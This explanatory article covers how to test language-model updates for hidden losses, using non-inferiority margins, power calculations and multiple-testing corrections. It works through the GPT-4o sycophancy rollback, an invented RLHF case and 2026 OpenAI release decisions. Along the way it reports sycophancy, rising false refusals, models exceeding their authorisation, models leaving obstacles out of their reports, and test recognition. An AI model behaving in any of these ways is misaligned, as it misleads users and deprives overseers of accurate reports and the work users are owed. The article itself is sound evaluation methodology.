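On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

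OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The automatic tests generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its release tests measured it. It released the update despite the testers' concerns because users in the trial seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

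The trial was probably weaker evidence than it seemed, because it partly measured what the training had optimised. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had added a reward signal based on the same kind of ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later added that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and neither statement gives any scores.

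After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let volunteers try some updates early. It also said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a release, even if the user trial looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy metric or the testers' judgement.

### Listing the losses and making a fair comparison

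The first step is to list what the update could make worse, based on how it changes the model. The second is to choose a metric that was not used in training for each item on the list.

| What the update does | Possible loss | Metric to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on users' ratings | Flattery | How often the model corrects a user's false claim |
| Trains the model to refuse | False refusals | Refusals of new harmless prompts |
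| Raises a reward score | Errors that the reward model overrates | Blind human comparisons, or a held-out reward model |
| Trains on preferences | Fewer ideas | Number of distinct good answers |
| Compresses the model | Lost skill on a few tasks | Accuracy on each task separately |

Evaluators can find other losses to check for in published system cards. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate evaluations for jailbreaks, hallucinations, health and obeying restrictions. No list will be complete, so people should also use the new version without a particular metric in mind, as the GPT-4o testers did.

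Both versions of the model need the same prompts, temperature, number of samples and judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of models that grade essays, and all five version changes altered how strictly the judge graded. Answers can also change between identical runs, or when the hardware or software changes. In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues ran an unchanged Llama 3.1 8B twice with the same command, and 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. With different hardware or software, 2.4% to 2.8% switched. The switches nearly cancelled out, but they add noise.

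If the new version writes longer answers, the developer should repeat the comparison at equal length. When comparing two candidate updates trained by the same method, the developer should also compare their KL divergence from the original model, because one may have gained more only because it moved further from the original.

The developer should also decide in advance which older model to compare the new one with. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's safety report compares its new model with different predecessors on different measures, so that the new model always wins. He considers the sycophancy results the clearest example.

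### Non-inferiority margins

A non-inferiority margin is the largest loss on a metric that the developer declares acceptable before seeing the results. The idea comes from trials that compare a new drug with an established one. According to the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, the new drug passes if the upper end of the 95% interval for its loss is below the margin. Suppose a developer will accept a rise in false refusals of at most 2 percentage points:

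| Measured rise | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | −1 to 1 | Passes |
| 1 point | 0.5 to 1.5 | Passes, although the new version is measurably worse |
| 0 points | −3 to 3 | Inconclusive |
| 7 points | 3 to 11 | Fails |

People easily misread the third result as "no loss". The measured rise is zero, but the true rise could be 3 points.

Claims of "no loss" often don't specify how large a drop would count as a loss. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original. None came with a numerical margin set in advance or with item-by-item results for the tasks it relied on. The audit only covers whether the published evidence could support the claims, so Singh doesn't call any of them false.

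#### Choosing a margin

The FDA defines the margin that matters to patients as the largest clinically acceptable loss. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reports that commenters on the draft guidance called this definition unclear and subjective, but that the FDA kept it. A margin for a language model is equally a matter of judgement, but the developer can base it on consequences. If a product gets a million harmless requests a day, a rise of 2 percentage points in the share it refuses means 20,000 more refusals a day.

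The developer can also report the smallest margin that the data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. Readers who think a 2-point margin is too lenient can then apply their own.

A result that falls within a margin is much weaker evidence if the margin was chosen after the results were known. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of steering language models, a reviewer suggested a margin of 7 points after the main results were known. All five comparisons fell within it, but the researchers labelled the finding exploratory because nobody had independently shown that a 7-point difference was negligible.

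#### Whether the test could have found a loss

The FDA warns that two drugs can look alike in a trial because neither worked. Similarly, two versions of a model will look equally good on harmless prompts so easy that any recent model answers them. To check for this, the developer can also test a version that should fail, such as the old model with an overcautious system prompt. If the metric doesn't detect that failure, a pass for the update is little evidence that it hasn't become worse.

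The test also needs enough prompts. If the update causes no true loss, the number needed for an 80% chance of passing is

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √p / margin)²,

where p is the share of prompts that exactly one version gets right, and the test has a 5% risk of passing an update whose true loss equals the margin. (For the stricter 95% interval in the FDA guidance, 1.96 replaces 1.645.) Singh compared two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 maths problems. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 points, but on 17.7% of the problems just one of them was right. A margin of 2 points would therefore take 2,730 problems, and a margin of 1 point four times as many. Singh gives 2,730 as the number needed to show equivalence. It does give an 80% chance of ruling out a loss, but only about a 60% chance of ruling out both a loss and a gain of more than 2 points.

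After an inconclusive result, a developer may keep adding labels until the update passes. With an ordinary test, each extra check increases the chance of passing by luck. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) proposes a method that lets the developer stop at any time. The method tests whether accuracy improved by more than a chosen tolerance, worsened by more than that, or changed by less.

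Zhou and colleagues tested a method that treats each statistical test as a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against a hypothesis, such as "accuracy rose by no more than 2 points", as each label arrives. If the hypothesis is true, no bet is favourable, and the chance of ever reaching 40 units is at most 1 in 40. A wrong verdict requires reaching 40 units against one of two true hypotheses, so the total risk is at most 5%. A model judge helps choose which prompts people label. In the experiments, the method needed fewer labels than the others they tried.

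### How averages and composite scores hide losses

Suppose a developer tests two versions on ten tasks. On nine of them, 100 questions go from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right. On the tenth, 70 go from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. With b losses and c gains, Kübler and colleagues' measure of the drop simplifies to

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

Pooling all ten tasks gives z = (970 − 930)/√1,900 = 0.9, a difference that chance could easily produce. The tenth task alone gives z = 40/√100 = 4, which chance would very rarely produce. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend a second test, which takes the largest z of any task and simulates how large that maximum would be by chance. Their pooled test works best when a change harms many tasks slightly, and the second test works best when it harms only one.

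A version of Llama 3.1 8B with its weights compressed to 8 bits may be a real example of an average hiding a loss on one task. Its accuracy over all tasks fell by 0.11 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), but its largest drop on a single task was significant (p = 0.014). However, this was one of ten variants of Llama 3.1 8B tested, and even if none was worse than the original, at least one result this extreme would occur about one time in eight.

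An average can also hide changes in individual answers. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, and in 145 of them the two models had identical accuracy. In 128 of those 145, they still got different questions right. Other losses don't affect accuracy. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while the diversity of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

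The developer should therefore report results for each type of prompt, using types chosen in advance. Combining different metrics into one composite score raises another problem, because someone has to decide how much a gain on one metric can offset a loss on another. A composite does need only one statistical test. The FDA notes this advantage for drug trials, but also advises examining the components carefully. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024), a paper by three Spotify researchers, adds that a good composite takes long research and wide agreement within a company, and that it usually leaves out some of the metrics that shouldn't get worse.

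### False gains and failed safeguards

Suppose an update has no effect on any of eight scores, and each test has a 5% chance of showing a gain by accident. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false gain is

1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%.

If a model has not changed on any of eight independent scores, ordinary 95% intervals still have an 18% chance of showing a gain on at least one. This counts only false gains, which are half of the expected errors, since the other half look like losses. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) calculates the same chance as 22% for ten outcomes. If a gain on any one of the eight scores would count as success, the simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5% error rate by eight and test each score at 0.625%. This only works if the developer fixes the list of scores in advance.

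Safeguards have the opposite problem, because the update must pass all of them. If eight independent safeguards each have a 90% chance of passing a harmless update, the chance that it passes all eight is

0.9⁸ = 43%.

Schultzberg and colleagues describe a rule that allows a release if at least one success metric improves significantly and every safeguard metric passes a non-inferiority test, which checks that it has not worsened by more than a set margin. They prove that the safeguard tests don't need a stricter significance level. An update that worsens a safeguard metric by more than its margin can be released only if it passes that metric's test by chance, and requiring it to pass other tests too can't make this more likely.

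Each safeguard test needs more power when an update must pass several. With ten independent safeguards at 80% power each, a harmless update passes them all less than 11% of the time. To give a harmless update at least a 90% chance of passing eight safeguards, the developer can divide the permitted 10% chance of failure by eight and plan each test for 98.75% power. This takes about 70% more prompts per test than 90% power does. If the metrics tend to move together, the chance of passing is higher than these figures.

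### An invented case

The following case is invented. A company uses RLHF to make its assistant more helpful and better at refusing dangerous requests. These are the results, with the two margins that it set beforehand:

| Measure | Before | After | 95% interval | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 1.2 | 1.6 | – | – |
| Win rate according to a model judge, 2,000 prompts | – | 60% | 58% to 62% | – |
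| Harm rate on 2,000 dangerous requests | 3.0% | 1.5% | Fall of 0.6 to 2.4 points | – |
| Win rate according to people, 200 prompts | – | 52% | 45% to 59% | – |
| Distinct answers out of ten | 5.2 | 3.1 | Loss of 1.8 to 2.4 | 1 |
| False refusals on 300 harmless prompts | 4% | 11% | Rise of about 3 to 11 points | 2 points |

The first three rows don't establish that the model improved, even though all three look favourable. The reward score is weak evidence because the company trained the model to raise it. The judge's 60% lies just outside the interval for the human win rate, so the judge probably favours the new style. The human result is inconclusive. If the true win rate were 55%, a sample of 200 would show a significant gain only about 29% of the time.

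The fall in the harm rate may well be real, but the model now refuses more harmless requests too, so it has probably become generally more cautious. The entire interval for the rise in false refusals lies above the 2-point margin. Variety also fell by more than the company agreed to accept.

The company should not release this version. Two losses exceed the company's limits, and although safety probably improved, there is no good evidence that users would prefer the new answers.

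A composite score could have supported either decision, depending on its weights. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judge's win rate rose by 10 points and the share of safe answers by 1.5, while the share of harmless prompts answered fell by 7 and the share of distinct answers by 21. With equal weights, the composite falls by 4.1 points. With weights of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, in that order, it rises by 2.7.

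#### Finding the cause

The company then breaks down the false refusals by prompt type:

| Harmless prompts | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| 60 about medicine | 3 | 20 |
| 240 others | 9 | 13 |

Most of the damage is in one area. Staff also read the answers on which the metrics disagree, starting with those the judge preferred but people didn't. Many of these begin with a long warning. The judge seems to reward such warnings, which would explain part of its 60%.

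The company also tests versions of the model saved earlier in the same training run:

| KL divergence from the original | Judge's win rate | False refusals | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 50% | 4% | 5.2 |
| 5 nats | 56% | 5% | 4.6 |
| 10 nats | 58% | 7% | 3.9 |
| 20 nats | 60% | 11% | 3.1 |

On a plot with the gain on one axis and the loss on the other, these versions form a curve. The first 5 nats bring more than half of the judged gain and only one of the seven extra points of false refusals, so stopping earlier might solve much of the problem. Plotting the curves also makes it fairer to compare two training methods. A method that causes fewer false refusals at the same win rate offers a better trade-off, whereas a difference between the final versions may only mean that one run lasted longer. The company still needs people to assess the gain, since the judge appears biased,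 and it needs to test the version it picks on new prompts.

#### What would change the verdict

More prompts of the same kind would be unlikely to help the rejected version, since the lowest plausible rise is already about 3 points. Human labels might help it. If 15 of the new version's 33 counted refusals were really full answers, the corrected rise would be 2 points, and the result would be inconclusive, though still not a pass.

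The 300 prompts were too few for a pass. Even if both versions had refused exactly 4%, the interval would have extended about 3 points either side of zero, which is wider than the margin. An 80% chance of passing takes about 1,500 prompts if the two results are treated as separate samples, but only about 600 if the company compares the versions prompt by prompt and 3% of the prompts change from answered to refused or back. If the true rise is 1 point, as it may be for the version at 5 nats, the company would need several times as many prompts.

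The company might also find that its users rarely ask medical questions and that the 2-point margin was stricter than necessary. It could then set a new margin, but it would have to test the update against that margin on fresh prompts. The measured loss in distinct answers might shrink if the company counted only good answers, because the lost ones may have been poor. If people preferred the new version on 55% of about 800 prompts, the company would have a real benefit to weigh against the losses, but those losses would still exceed its margins.

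### Two OpenAI models in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and avoiding "laziness" on difficult work. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models, but it fell short in staying within its authorisation and in reporting its work to users. A single score for completing tasks might have shown only the improvement.

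OpenAI did release GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests it refuses. An average over the alignment tests could have hidden the increase in omissions. Whether that increase was acceptable depends on its size and on what OpenAI had decided beforehand to tolerate.

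GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. As Mowshowitz argues, similar scores may therefore conceal some decline.

### Whether enough metrics will always veto a change

One objection to this procedure is that any update makes something worse, so a developer who measures enough things will never release anything. Even a harmless update often fails when there are many underpowered tests, as the 43% figure shows. Adding prompts can give the tests enough power, but people have to label some of them, and the FDA acknowledges that requiring success on several outcomes can raise the chance of missing a real benefit. The list of metrics that can block a release should therefore be short, and include only those where a loss really would lead the developer to withhold the update. A bad result on any other metric can be a reason to read outputs or run a new test.

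Setting a margin addresses another part of the objection, because it allows small losses. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how well 12 models solved puzzles in English and Korean, with a margin of 10 points. Four models had statistically significant differences between the languages, but of at most 4.8 points, so all 12 passed.

Spotify's full rule is stricter because it also blocks a change if any metric gets significantly worse, even by less than the margin. The objection would have some merit if this rule were applied to automatic scores on very large samples. With 100,000 harmless prompts per version, a rise in false refusals from 4.0% to 4.2% is statistically significant, but few developers would want to reject a useful update because of it.

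Some updates will still fail because they cause a loss that the developer had called unacceptable, which is what the veto is meant to prevent. The developer can decide that the gain is worth the loss, but should then say so instead of reporting only the gain.

Losses that each fall within the margin can also add up over successive updates. If six updates in a row each add 1.5 points of false refusals, each may pass a 2-point margin, but false refusals end up 9 points higher than at the start. The developer should therefore compare each new version with a fixed older version as well as with the one just before it.
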